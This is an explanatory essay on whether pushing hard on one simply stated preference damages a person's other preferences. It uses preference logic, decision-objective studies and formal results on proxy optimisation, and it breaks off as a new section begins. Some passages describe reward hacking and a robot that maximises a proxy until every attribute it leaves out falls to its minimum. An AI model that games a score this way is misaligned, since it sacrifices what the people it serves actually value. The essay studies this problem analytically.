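# Whether pursuing one simple preference harms a person's other preferences

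## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A preference is a comparison in which a person favours one thing over another. Most of the preferences that people can put into words concern one situation at a time, such as wanting to work without the urge to stop, to speak at a meeting without fear, or simply to be happier. Each covers only a small part of what the person cares about. People can pursue such a wish very hard, by rearranging their lives or by altering their minds with a technique or a drug. The question is whether doing so damages the rest of what they want. Philosophers and economists supplied most of the vocabulary for this question. People who wanted to stop procrastinating have also argued over it, as have theorists who study what goes wrong when someone maximises a simplified goal.

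### A constructed example, and the words for it

Suppose a woman has 12 spare hours a week. She spends 2 of them writing a report, 5 resting and 5 with friends. Soon after she sits down to write, she feels an urge to stop, and she usually gives in. She pictures herself writing at her desk on a Tuesday evening without the urge, and she wants that.

We can call her wish a scenario preference, meaning a conscious preference about one imagined situation that specifies only a few of the situation's features. She has compared two versions of Tuesday evening without thinking about how long the session would run or about Wednesday.

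The closest concept in the literature is the "partial preference" described in *Simple and composite partial preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of how to make AI systems do what people want. A partial preference exists within a person's mental model of a situation, and a brief description of the situation is enough to bring it out. In the post's example, ten firefighters could enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, with a 10% chance that all of them die. One person answers at once that no object of merely sentimental value is worth a life. This is a simple partial preference because it involves one model and one comparison. Another person decides only after thinking about the relic's history, the believers who would miss it, the firefighters' youth and the risks they accept as professionals. That person uses reasoning to combine many partial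 preferences into an answer. The woman's wish is a simple partial preference. If she had reasoned about her whole week, she would have taken into account more of what she cares about.

Attributes are the features of an outcome that matter to her: progress on the report, rest and friendship. Hours measure these only roughly. The post *Working hurts less than procrastinating, we fear the twinge of starting* tentatively suggests that reading random articles to procrastinate does not restore mental energy. If so, some of her 5 hours of "rest" may give her very little rest.

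Her full preference is how she would rank all the outcomes open to her, taking into account everything she cares about. Even in a simple example, this ranking is large. There are 91 ways to divide 12 hours among three activities in whole hours, and a full preference ranks all 91, with ties allowed. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, another Alignment Forum post, uses the same phrase for something larger, a utility function that assigns a number to every possible world and is built from many partial preferences.

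Ordinary speech blurs the four meanings of "prefer" that Hausman (2012) distinguishes in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*. If the woman enjoys an evening with friends more than an evening at the desk, she prefers friends in the sense of enjoyment. She prefers stopping in the sense of choice, because she stops. A third sense, favouring, as when a university favours some applicants, isn't relevant here. The fourth is comparative evaluation, a judgement that one thing is better than another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also takes as the basic concept. Such a judgement can be partial, ranking options by one criterion, or total, ranking them by every consideration the person thinks relevant. In Hausman's example, Margaret Thatcher might object to government health care on ideological grounds yet support strengthening the National Health Service on political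 ones. To reach a total ranking, she would have to weigh these grounds against each other, which takes work and leaves room for mistakes.

A full preference is a total evaluation in this sense, but a scenario preference differs slightly from Hausman's partial evaluation. The woman could apply the criterion "better for my career" to every week of her life, whereas her wish concerns a single evening.

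Whether anyone has a full preference is disputed. Hausman thinks that economists mostly use "preferences" to mean total evaluations, and that they should. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) rejects both claims and argues that economics can do without the kind of explicit definition he wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture much of the content of human values, and that a utility function neglects the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. The values of an evening with an old friend and a finished chapter might be incommensurable. Assuming for now that the woman has a full preference makes the question easy to state.

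Hausman adds that total rankings determine what people choose, unless they make a mistake in carrying out the choice. But the woman may judge that another half hour of writing would be best, all things considered, and get up anyway. This report therefore uses "motivation" to mean what moves a person to act now, as distinct from what they judge best. "Mind-hacking" means deliberately changing one's own urges, aversions or habits through psychological techniques, drugs or devices.

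She can also pursue her wish with more or less force. Optimisation means searching the available options for the one that scores highest on a stated goal, and it is stronger when it covers more options. Suppose she scores each week by the number of hours she writes without an urge to stop. Trying three desks is weak optimisation, while searching through every possible schedule, medicine, job and city is strong optimisation. Her score is a proxy, a simpler goal that she pursues in place of her full preference. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples: people care about education and measure test scores, or care about health and count steps. The woman's proxy already differs from her wish, which was for a better evening, because she needs something to count in order to search.

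A side effect is a change in an attribute or a situation that the stated preference did not mention. Side effects can be welcome or unwelcome.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who worry about wishes like hers tend to confuse three claims, each of which can be true without the next: that the wish is incomplete as stated, that acting on it changes other things, and that those changes are bad by her own standards.

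Incompleteness is the easiest to establish, because the wish does not include rest or friends. Almost any wish short enough to say aloud is incomplete in this way, so incompleteness alone gives her no reason to worry.

Now suppose that her phone was causing the urge. She leaves it in the kitchen, writes for her usual 2 hours without wanting to get up, and still has 5 hours of rest and 5 with friends. The wish was just as incomplete as before, but none of the other things she cares about changed. She can't tell from the wording of the wish whether an action will have side effects, because that depends on causes in the world and in her head.

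In a different version, the urge disappears and she writes for 4 hours, rests for 3 and sees friends for 5. An attribute outside the wish has changed a lot. But perhaps she had been "resting" mostly out of reluctance to write. When asked to compare the two weeks, she ranks the new one higher, so this large side effect does no damage.

Or she writes for 9 hours, rests for 2 and sees friends for 1. Every Tuesday looks exactly as she pictured it, but she ranks this week well below the old one. All three claims hold in this version.

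"Bad by her own lights" can describe a single loss or the whole outcome. An hour less of rest may be a loss taken by itself and yet part of a week that she ranks higher overall. Because she has only 12 hours, nearly every use of her time means giving something up, and is bad in that thin sense. The claim worth arguing about is that the whole outcome is bad, which depends on what one compares it with. She might end up better off than when she started but worse off than if she had acted on the same wish more gently. Asking only whether she is glad she did it would miss that loss. Her friends' disappointment counts in this comparison only as far as she cares about it, though they may have a separate complaint of their own.

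All of this assumes that her ranking stays the same while she acts, but it may change, because there is more than one way to satisfy a preference.

### Changing the world to fit the preference, or the mind that holds it

In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke adopts a definition on which a preference is satisfied when its content is true, even if the person doesn't know about it or feel satisfied. A preference can then be satisfied either by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. If Ann prefers an apple to the banana she is holding, someone can hand her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. The second method looks monstrous when applied to a starving man, since it means persuading him to want to die.

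Zinke asks a moral question within preference utilitarianism, the view that an action is good if and only if it maximises the overall satisfaction of preferences. She points out that the view, as usually stated, is neutral between giving people what they want and changing what they want, and she thinks that changing a preference is sometimes right. For example, if a teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons can't fix, her parents might do best to interest her in painting or punk. Similarly, if a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and one wants the sea and the other the mountains, both can get what they want only if one of them comes to want something different.

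The woman with the report is harder to fit into this division, because what she wants to change is in her own mind. Suppose that a drug removes her urge to stop. In Zinke's terms she has changed the facts, because the urge is gone but her preference about it is the same. To use the other method, she would have to stop minding the urge. (Zinke concedes in a footnote that preferences are parts of the world too, and that her labels are not quite accurate.) Mind-hacking can therefore serve either method. The choice matters because changing the preference also changes how she will judge the result, whereas changing only the urge leaves her original ranking in place. A drug meant for the urge might do both, and she may come to care less about seeing her friends. She might then rank 9 hours of writing and 1 of friendship at the top, though she had earlier ranked it near the bottom.

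An obvious objection is that people do not want others meddling with their preferences, and that this wish counts too. Zinke replies that one should change that wish first. Once the woman no longer minds having her preferences changed, changing them violates nothing. This reply is unsettling because it works on its own terms. Zinke takes it to the limit by imagining a preference adjustment machine, which deletes every unsatisfied preference a person has and installs the strongest possible desires for whatever happens to be the case, such as a passionate wish that the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, if it did. Everyone who plugs in is perfectly satisfied. A theory that only adds up satisfaction implies that everyone ought to plug in, which Zinke finds hard to accept, as many of her readers probably do.

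She considers a rule to block it: satisfy people's actual preferences first, and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. The rule gives sensible answers for the pop star and for the machine, but she worries that nothing in preference utilitarianism supports it. The reasons that come to mind concern autonomy, or people forming their own preferences, and these don't fit naturally into a theory that values only satisfaction. The woman's question is about her own good, not morality, but it raises the same difficulty. Anyone who says that she damaged her other preferences has to specify which preferences they mean, and at what time she held them.

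### Where people argued it out

Much of the informal argument took place between 2009 and 2011 on LessWrong, a discussion site about human reasoning. It grew out of a practical complaint about akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement, typically by procrastinating. *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, a post on the site, says that defeating akrasia seemed to be the top priority for many readers. The post introduces a book that treats the struggle as bargaining between a person's shorter-term and longer-term interests, and it passes on a warning about willpower, that these bargains can leave someone acting against both. Readers who wanted to stop procrastinating went on to ask what else they would change in themselves. In 2009 two frequent commenters, Vladimir Nesov and P. J. Eby, disagreed about how closely motivation is tied to preference.

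Wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward circuits, gave the same readers an extreme example of self-change. *Wanting vs Liking*, a page on the site's wiki by Vladimir_Nesov, Byrnes and lukeprog, covers the difference between being drawn to something and enjoying it, and lists four posts on the subject from 2010 and 2011. One of these, *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, addresses a commenter's question about why a mind would need two forms of motivation.

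The other body of work is formal and studies misspecified goals, where someone maximises a function that captures only part of what matters. Neth studies the conditions under which maximising a proxy utility function is harmful, and suggests that they create problems for anyone who wants to apply decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. This matters in practice to AI alignment researchers, because a common aim in their field is to build systems that act on human preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* challenges that aim.

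## How much a preference about one scenario leaves undecided

Suppose the woman with the unfinished report says, "It would be better to have the report done." To count how much of her full preference this reveals, we can simplify each of her three attributes to two values. By the end of the week, the report is done or it isn't, she is rested or tired, and she has seen her friends or she hasn't. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible weeks, and a full preference covers all 28 pairs of them. The number of pairs her sentence settles depends on what she assumes about rest and friends.

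### Two readings of one sentence

Preference logic studies what follows from statements about what someone prefers. Georg Henrik von Wright, one of its pioneers, assumed that whatever a person leaves unmentioned stays constant across the comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), his principle means that if someone prefers p to q, they do so both when some further feature r is present and when it is absent.

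Splitting the woman's sentence by rest gives two claims: being rested with the report done is better than being rested without it, and being tired with the report done is better than being tired without it. Splitting each claim again by friends gives four comparisons between weeks that differ only in the report. This is an other-things-equal preference, and it settles 4 of the 28 pairs.

She might instead mean that any week with the report done beats any week without it, which is a whatever-else preference. Four of the weeks have the report done and four don't, so this reading settles 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. For example, she would prefer a week in which she finishes the report but is tired and hasn't seen her friends to one in which she is rested and has seen them but hasn't finished the report. The other 12 pairs stay open, because the report is done in both weeks or in neither.

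Logicians also recognise much weaker readings. Under one, she means only that for every week without the report there is some better week with it. This doesn't determine which week she prefers in any particular pair.

A preference is underspecified when it fits many full preferences that would lead to different choices. Leaving out ties, eight weeks can be ranked in 40,320 ways. Of these, 2,520 fit the other-things-equal reading and 576 fit the whatever-else reading. So 2,520 women could all prefer, other things equal, to have the report done, yet each rank the weeks differently. Some would give up the report for an evening with friends, and others wouldn't.

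Three attributes are too few for a real life, and the numbers grow quickly.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Outcomes | Pairs | Settled, other things equal | Settled, whatever else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 512 | 262,144 |

With *n* attributes, the other-things-equal reading settles one pair in every 2ⁿ − 1, which is one in 7 for three attributes and one in 1,023 for ten. The whatever-else reading always settles more than half, so the gap between them widens as a person cares about more attributes.

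Suppose she adds that, other things equal, she would rather be rested than tired and would rather see her friends than not. Together, the three statements settle 19 of the 28 pairs, since a week that is better in at least one respect and worse in none must be better overall. With ten attributes, ten such statements settle 58,025 pairs, or about 11%. In every remaining pair, one week is better in some respects and worse in others. Other-things-equal preferences about single attributes can't settle these trade-offs, which she faces whenever her time is short.

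### Which reading people mean, and which one a search uses

Hansson (2009), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, recalls telling his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for the living room. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of about the same height, wood, finish and price, not that every round table is better than every square one. In an earlier paper, which *CP-nets* (2011) quotes, he wrote that most of the preferences people express or act on seem to be of this type.

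This is a philosopher's judgement about ordinary speech, but it also has independent support. Most people would say that it is better to have the report done than not, and better to see one's friends than not. These are compatible as other-things-equal preferences but contradictory as whatever-else preferences, because one would rank a week with the report and no friends above a week with friends and no report, and the other would rank them the opposite way. Nobody can consistently hold two whatever-else preferences about attributes that vary independently.

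A person can consistently hold a strict order of priorities, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a house buyer, Alice, who ranks cost first, then quality, then neighbourhood. Any house within her budget beats any house above it, however good the more expensive one is. That makes sense if the bank won't lend her more. The woman might give the report the same strict priority if she would lose her job for missing the deadline.

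"Other things equal" also has a looser sense, in which the other things only need to be normal. In an example from the same entry, a man prefers red wine to white, but not when the red is poisoned. On the strict reading, his preference applies to glasses that are alike except in colour, so it doesn't cover a choice between a poisoned red and a safe white. On the looser reading, he is talking about ordinary wine, which isn't poisoned. Likewise, the woman's wish is probably about a normal Tuesday, with a session of normal length.

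A search for the highest score has no such safeguard unless she builds it in. Suppose she gives a week 1 point if the report is done and 0 if it isn't. Every week with the report then outscores every week without it, as on the whatever-else reading. But the score also turns the other 12 pairs into ties, so a week with friends counts for no more than the same week without them, which she never said on either reading.

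The difference is greatest when resources are fixed. In her 12-hour week there were 91 ways to divide the time, in whole hours, among writing, rest and friends, which make 4,095 pairs of divisions. Suppose she wants more hours of writing, other things equal. This settles none of the pairs, because any extra hour of writing has to come from rest or friends. If she wants more hours of writing whatever else happens, she has settled 3,731 pairs, and the best week is the one with 12 hours of writing. She could express either preference in the same words. The two readings agree only when she finds an option that leaves everything else unchanged, as she did when she got rid of the urge by putting her phone in the kitchen.

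### A comparison inside a small mental model

Stuart Armstrong, who developed the idea of partial preferences, built the other-things-equal reading into his first definition of them, which compares two values of one feature of a world while everything else stays fixed. That definition couldn't express "the more people smile, the better the world is", which requires ranking three smiling people above two and two above one. His revised definition doesn't require everything else to stay fixed. It accepts any ordering of worlds that is transitive, meaning that if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. The ordering can leave most worlds unranked, so a person could rank just ten particular worlds. The preference about smiling keeps the other-things-equal reading, because it ranks two worlds only when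 they are alike in everything except the number of people smiling.

Armstrong identifies people's partial preferences by asking them about brief imagined situations, which he calls one-step hypotheticals. The woman in effect asked herself about one when she imagined Tuesday evening. The method's weakness is that the description determines what the person considers. She would probably say yes to "Would you like to write without the urge to stop?" but might say no to "Would you like to write until midnight without the urge to stop, and miss dinner with your sister?" She could give both answers sincerely without having changed her mind.

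Marvin Minsky suggests why minds rely on such reduced pictures. In *Wanting and Liking*, he complains that to answer questions such as whether he prefers physics to biology, he has to compress a great deal into one word. He suggests that the highest levels of the mind need very simple summaries, because a person whose feelings were too often mixed could rarely choose what to eat or which path to take. If he is right, people leave things out because it lets them act, and being certain of a wish is poor evidence that it covers everything they care about. Minsky thinks that the surer people are that they like what they are doing, the more completely they are suppressing their other ambitions. He offers this as a theory of the mind, without experiments.

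A brief description of a scenario often omits what happened to the person beforehand. Armstrong's post *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* describes someone who might prefer apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or might prefer oranges only after eating apples all week, out of boredom. If we ask this person "apple or orange?" on a Monday, we get a true answer that doesn't generalise to all circumstances.

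If a preference depends on the day, we can simply add the day to the description and ask again. Computer scientists do this with CP-nets (conditional preference networks), diagrams that show which attributes a preference depends on, with a table of preferences for each case. Suppose the woman prefers to have the report done when she is rested, but prefers to have left it when she is tired. This conditional preference still settles 4 pairs of weeks, but in the 2 pairs where she is tired, she now prefers the week in which she left the report. Someone who asked her only when she was rested would get those 2 wrong.

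Boredom makes preferences harder to describe, because the value of today's fruit depends on what came before it. A person therefore has to rank whole weeks of fruit. With one apple or orange a day, there are 128 possible weeks and 8,128 pairs of weeks to compare. Preferring an apple on Monday, other things equal, would settle only 64 of those pairs. Even that preference is too simple for someone who gets bored, since the better fruit for Monday may depend on the plan for Tuesday. Similarly, a woman who has been avoiding her desk for a month may love the idea of an evening of uninterrupted writing, but after nine such evenings she may want something else.

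Armstrong adds that a person who wants an apple today may expect to want another tomorrow, but then want an orange. Rewording the question won't fix this, because they would answer honestly and be wrong. He considers this a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time instead of at a single moment. In theory, he says, a single assessment could capture the variation through a preference about preferences, such as wanting to be able to follow different tastes at different times. A reader replied that these higher-level preferences are probably critical, and that one would also find a fair amount of real inconsistency in them.

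### What people leave off their own lists

A one-sentence wish naturally leaves things out, so a stronger test is whether people still omit much of what they care about when asked for all of it. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested this on business students, using decisions they had already faced or were about to make. They asked each student to list every objective that mattered to them in the decision, then showed them a master list of about 30 objectives. The students ticked the relevant ones and matched their own items to those. Any ticked objective without a match was one that the student recognized as relevant but hadn't thought of.

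| Decision | Students | Ticked as relevant | Thought of unaided | Only recognised on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an executive MBA programme | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

On average, the students missed slightly more than half of what they later called relevant. The internship study is the most striking of the three because its students were choosing internships at the time. They had a week to think and a reminder halfway through, and the researchers had encouraged them to consult other people.

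Students often failed to think of objectives that were important to them. In the first study, 71% had missed at least one of the five objectives they then ranked highest, and 10% had missed the top one. They ranked the objectives immediately after the matching exercise, so they might have favoured their own items to look competent. In the second study, Bond and colleagues therefore waited about a week before asking for rankings, when the students were less likely to remember which items they had produced. The figures were higher, at 79% and 35%. In the internship study, students rated the importance of objectives from 1 to 9. The ones they had thought of averaged 7.4, and the ones they had only recognised averaged 6.8.

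The internship students didn't rate every objective on the master list highly. To check whether a list of sensible-sounding objectives makes people claim to care about things they don't, the researchers included one that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and the students gave it only 2.9. But the number of omissions also depends on how finely the list is divided. It had separate entries for enhancing one's résumé and for becoming more attractive to employers, so a student who had written down only one of these might seem to have forgotten the other. However, students could match one of their own items to several entries, and Bond and colleagues thought they did so generously. The figure of one half is rough, but it would take a lot of overlapping entries to explain why a student's top priority was missing.

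Laziness is another possible explanation. The researchers reject it partly because the students who listed fewer objectives in the first study didn't later recognise more. This is a weak argument, since a student who cares about many things will tend to list more and recognise more. The week of deliberation in the internship study is better evidence against laziness.

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) later found similar omissions among 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic and 158 new MBA students. When they asked students why they had missed objectives in choosing a poster, 49% of those who gave a usable answer said in one way or another that they had thought too narrowly, and 36% that they hadn't thought hard enough. The researchers also sorted the objectives from the 2008 studies into four categories. Students in the first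 study had listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their best-covered category and 0.58 in their worst-covered one, whereas an even spread would have given 1.84 and 1.36. Some of this unevenness would arise by chance, because the researchers picked out each student's best and worst categories after counting. Still, an experiment supports the idea that people get stuck in one area. New MBA students who saw headings such as "personal costs" and "professional benefits" listed 12.7 objectives, against 9.2 for those who saw blank lines. Showing students four sample objectives made no reliable difference.

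If people do get stuck like this, the things the woman leaves out won't be a random sample of what she cares about. While thinking about work, she may list several professional aims and forget her friends.

All these participants were students, and the same three researchers ran both sets of studies. The studies also measured what people could put into words, which may differ from what they weigh when they choose. A student who forgets to write "near my family" may still consider it when an offer arrives from across the country. But someone who turns a wish into a score can search using only the objectives she has put into words. In the first study, students on average thought of about 6 of their 14 or so relevant objectives. If each objective is either met or not, every combination of the 6 covers 256 outcomes, which differ in the 8 objectives that the student cares about but didn't mention.

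### Badly stated preferences and missing ones

Sometimes a person's preference is settled, but their statement of it is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who says that they would rather have a dog than a cat. They may mean that they prefer having a dog and no cat to having a cat and no dog. If they already have a cat, they may mean that they would like a dog as well. If they already have a dog, they may mean that they would rather not add a cat. The speaker knows which they mean, so a single question can resolve the ambiguity.

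In other cases the person has no ranking to state. This is often harmless, since someone who prefers one of five objects to all the others can take it without ranking the other four. But suppose the woman has to choose between finishing a chapter and spending the weekend with an old friend, and can't say which is better. She may have an answer that she could discover by thinking longer. She may have no answer yet but be able to settle the matter either way, in which case thinking longer would mean making up her mind. Or she may be unable to settle it at all, because she can't compare the advantages of the two. The encyclopedia's examples of this last case include choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

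*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) gives two small models that precisely distinguish ignorance of a person's preferences from a real gap in them. Both models score options on three criteria, which we can take to be progress, rest and friendship.

In the model of ignorance, we know only that the woman prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0), and that a score that two options share doesn't affect how she ranks them. We can infer that she prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), since only the shared score has changed. We can't tell how she ranks (1, 1, 1) against (0, 2, 2), though she may know.

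In the model of a real gap, we know her whole rule. One option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of the three criteria and doesn't trail by 2 or more points on any. By this rule, (1, 1, 0) isn't at least as good as (0, 0, 2), because it wins on progress and rest but trails by 2 on friendship. And (0, 0, 2) isn't at least as good as (1, 1, 0), because it wins on only one criterion. Her rule doesn't rank these two options, so asking her more questions wouldn't produce a ranking.

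Being unable to compare two options differs from finding them equally good. If she were indifferent between the chapter and the weekend, a small improvement to either, such as a free lunch, should make her prefer that option. If she can't compare them, she may still be undecided after the lunch is added. Cailloux and Destercke mention another study's behavioural test, which counts two options as incomparable when a person will pay a small price to postpone the choice. They also define a preference as an attraction that stays the same when irrelevant details of the presentation change, and infer from shifts in people's answers that many preferences are incomplete in this sense.

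If the woman has no ranking between finishing her chapter and spending the weekend with her friend, she can work through the weekend and finish the chapter without choosing the worse option by her own standards, though she may still miss her friend. But a ranking with gaps can rule out a lot. She may be unable to compare those two options and still be certain that either is better than spending both days at her desk, too tired to finish anything.

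## How pursuing the stated preference hard damages what it leaves out

Pursuing a stated preference can leave a person worse off even if the first steps improve her life. We can see how this happens by putting numbers on what the woman with the unfinished report cares about.

### Twelve hours and one score

Suppose a week is worth ln(writing) + ln(rest) + ln(friends) to her, where each term is the natural logarithm of the hours she spends on that activity. Each extra hour adds less than the one before, so her second hour with friends adds 0.69 and her tenth adds only 0.11. She always gets at least 1 hour of each. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so she ranks weeks by the product of the three numbers of hours.

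She now scores her weeks by hours of writing alone and pushes the score up, taking the time equally from rest and friends.

| Writing, rest, friends | Product | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 5 | 50 | 3.91 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 64 | 4.16 |
| 6, 3, 3 | 54 | 3.99 |
| 8, 2, 2 | 32 | 3.47 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 10 | 2.30 |

At the start, extra writing raises her value at a rate of 1/2 per hour, while giving up rest or friendship lowers it at only 1/5 per hour. The rates are equal at 4 hours each of writing, rest and friendship, and beyond that point she loses more than she gains by writing more. At 11 − √21 hours of writing, or about 6.4, she is back to her starting value. Between 4 and 6.4 hours she is better off than when she began, but worse off than if she had stopped at 4. Past 6.4 hours she is worse off than when she began. Her score rises throughout, so she can't tell from it when she has started to lose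 value.

These results depend on the logarithms. If a week were worth 2 × writing + rest + friends, she would start at 14 and reach 22, her best possible week, with ten hours of writing. She would lose just as much rest and time with friends, but she would think the exchange worthwhile. The damage arises because each hour of rest or time with friends matters more to her the fewer she has.

The early gains aren't guaranteed either. If she had begun with 4 hours of each, any extra writing would have hurt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on reward hacking (raising a score without achieving what it was supposed to measure), includes a small numerical example of both patterns. The example has five possible outputs and two proxies, with all rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Optimising one proxy raises the true reward to about 0.666 at first, but pushing harder lowers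 it to 0.398. The other proxy most overrates an output that was already common, and optimising it lowers the true reward from the start.

Suppose the woman also spends 4 hours a week reading articles that neither rest her nor interest her, for a total of 16 hours. If she gives those 4 hours to writing, she goes from (2, 5, 5) to (6, 5, 5), and her value rises from 3.91 to 5.01 without taking time from the other things she cares about. The harm begins when those hours run out and more writing has to take time from the other two. Her value falls to 4.85 at (8, 4, 4), to 3.87 at (12, 2, 2), which is slightly below where she started, and to 2.64 at (14, 1, 1).

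So a chronic procrastinator may pursue "more writing" for a while without giving up anything else she values. But the score gives her no reason to use up the wasted hours first. If she took the same 4 hours from time with her friends and kept reading the articles, she would also score 6, and her value would be 3.40.

### What happens to attributes outside the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved general results of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human gives a robot a goal, but the mathematics applies equally to a person who gives herself one.

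A state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute the human cares about. Her utility U(s) and a cost function C(s) are both continuous and rise with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and each attribute *i* has a minimum value bᵢ. The robot's proxy depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*, and is continuous and rises with each of those. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising the proxy without limit. In the woman's case, *L* is 3, *J* is 1, C(s) is writing + rest + friends − 12, and every minimum is 1.

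Their first theorem is that if the world settles at some final state e, every attribute *k* that the proxy leaves out ends at its floor (eₖ = bₖ).

Suppose the robot has finished raising the proxy and the woman still has 1.5 hours with friends. Moving a few of those minutes to writing would raise the proxy, since time with friends doesn't affect it, so the robot hadn't finished. The same argument works for any omitted attribute above its floor. The robot doesn't have to be hostile to friendship, or even represent it.

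Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state may not be bad. Their second theorem addresses when it is. It uses compact sets, which here are sets that include their own boundary and don't extend to infinity in any direction. The theorem concerns the set of feasible states, C(s) ≤ 0, that have utility of at least *u*. This set is compact for every number *u* if and only if, for every *u*, every proxy that omits something, and every omitted attribute *k*, there is a threshold B such that if bₖ < B, full optimisation eventually takes utility down to *u* or below.

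Loosely, compactness means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible to reach or undesirable. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, there is no limit to how much value the human can lose. When rest and friends each have a floor of 1 hour, the woman's final value is 2.30. If each could fall to 0.1 hours, she would write for 11.8 hours and her final value would be −2.14. As the floors approach zero, her final value falls without limit.

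The paper also describes a common situation in which compactness holds. It defines the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly the extra utility from using a little more of the scarce resource on it. Compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises, and shrinks towards zero, as the attribute grows. This result also assumes that utility and cost are sums of separate terms, one per attribute, and that the cost of more of an attribute never becomes negligible. The woman's sensitivity to writing meets the condition because it is 1 divided by her hours of writing. In the version where writing always counts double, her sensitivity to it stays at 2, so harm is no longer guaranteed.

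The theorem covers every proxy that leaves something out, however much it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the designers optimise for revenue and engagement quality, overall value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with any other pair of attributes. Likewise, if the woman adds rest to her score and weighs it against writing as she really does, she will spend 5.5 hours on each and 1 hour with friends. Her value is then 3.41, better than 2.30 but still below the 3.91 she started with.

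### Is this the right account of when optimisation hurts?

Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm, because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak to guarantee harm because the second theorem also requires the floors to be low enough, and they may not be. In Neth's example, utility is happiness plus beauty, x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising happiness alone produces no beauty and about 4.25 units of happiness, so utility is also about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who began at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a slight gain for someone who began at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

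The woman's case works the same way. If her need for sleep and her family's standing invitations kept rest and time with friends from falling below 3 hours each, she could write for at most 6 hours. However hard she pushed, she would end at 3.99, slightly above where she started. Any minimum above about 2.8 hours would keep her from ending up worse off than she began.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. We can rescale the woman's values to lie between 0 and 1 by replacing each value v with 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Her starting week becomes 0.98 and her ten-hour week 0.91. She ranks the weeks exactly as before and still regrets the ten-hour week, but the theorem no longer applies to her. Compactness doesn't capture what went wrong, because it can fail when we only change the numbers attached to the same ranking.

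Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, holds when every best possible state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Fully optimising the proxy then misses the best state, because it leaves every omitted attribute at its floor. The woman's preferences meet this condition because her best week is (4, 4, 4). But a person can miss the best state and still end up better off than they are now, as the example with the 3-hour floors shows.

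Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is now above its floor, and that its fall to the floor would leave the person worse off than now, whatever else she gained. Friendship is such an attribute for the woman. With 1 hour for friends, the best she can do is split the other 11 evenly between writing and rest, which gives a value of 3.41. Full optimisation must therefore leave her below her present value of 3.91. If the floors were 3 hours, she could spend 3 hours with friends and 4.5 each on writing and rest, for a value of 4.11. Actual Balance would then fail, and harm would not be guaranteed.

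This account is better, partly because it requires so little of the person. Actual Balance needs only a ranking, without numbers, and Neth notes that the ranking can have gaps. The woman may be unable to say whether a finished chapter is better than a weekend with an old friend. She only needs to be sure that her present life is better than any she could have with almost no friends.

Neth thinks the condition is often plausible because the world as we find it is at least somewhat well-rounded. That seems right for most people's lives, though not for all. A man who already sees nobody can't lose friends by working harder, and if he has little else to lose, he may be right to devote himself to his work.

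Neth also suggests two measures of the damage. The woman's ideal proxy loss is the difference between her best week and the week that her score leads to, 4.16 − 2.30 = 1.86. Her actual proxy loss is the difference between her starting week and that same final week, 3.91 − 2.30 = 1.61. She should work out what she wants before she searches if the effort, measured on the same scale, is less than her ideal proxy loss of 1.86. Otherwise she does better to use the crude score, despite the harm it does.

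All of these results describe the end of the process, as Neth acknowledges, and don't show how quickly it gets there. The model also leaves out uncertainty and every cause of change other than the optimiser. A friend who turns up uninvited, for example, may save the woman's evening. Neth grants that a lack of control can prevent the harm, but thinks it would be unwise to rely on this. The harm can also begin well before the end. The woman passes her break-even point at 6.4 hours of writing, with more than 3 hours still to add.

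### Means that nobody pictured

The woman could have foreseen the harms described so far by asking where the extra hours would come from. Harm can also come from a method that the person who made the wish never thought of.

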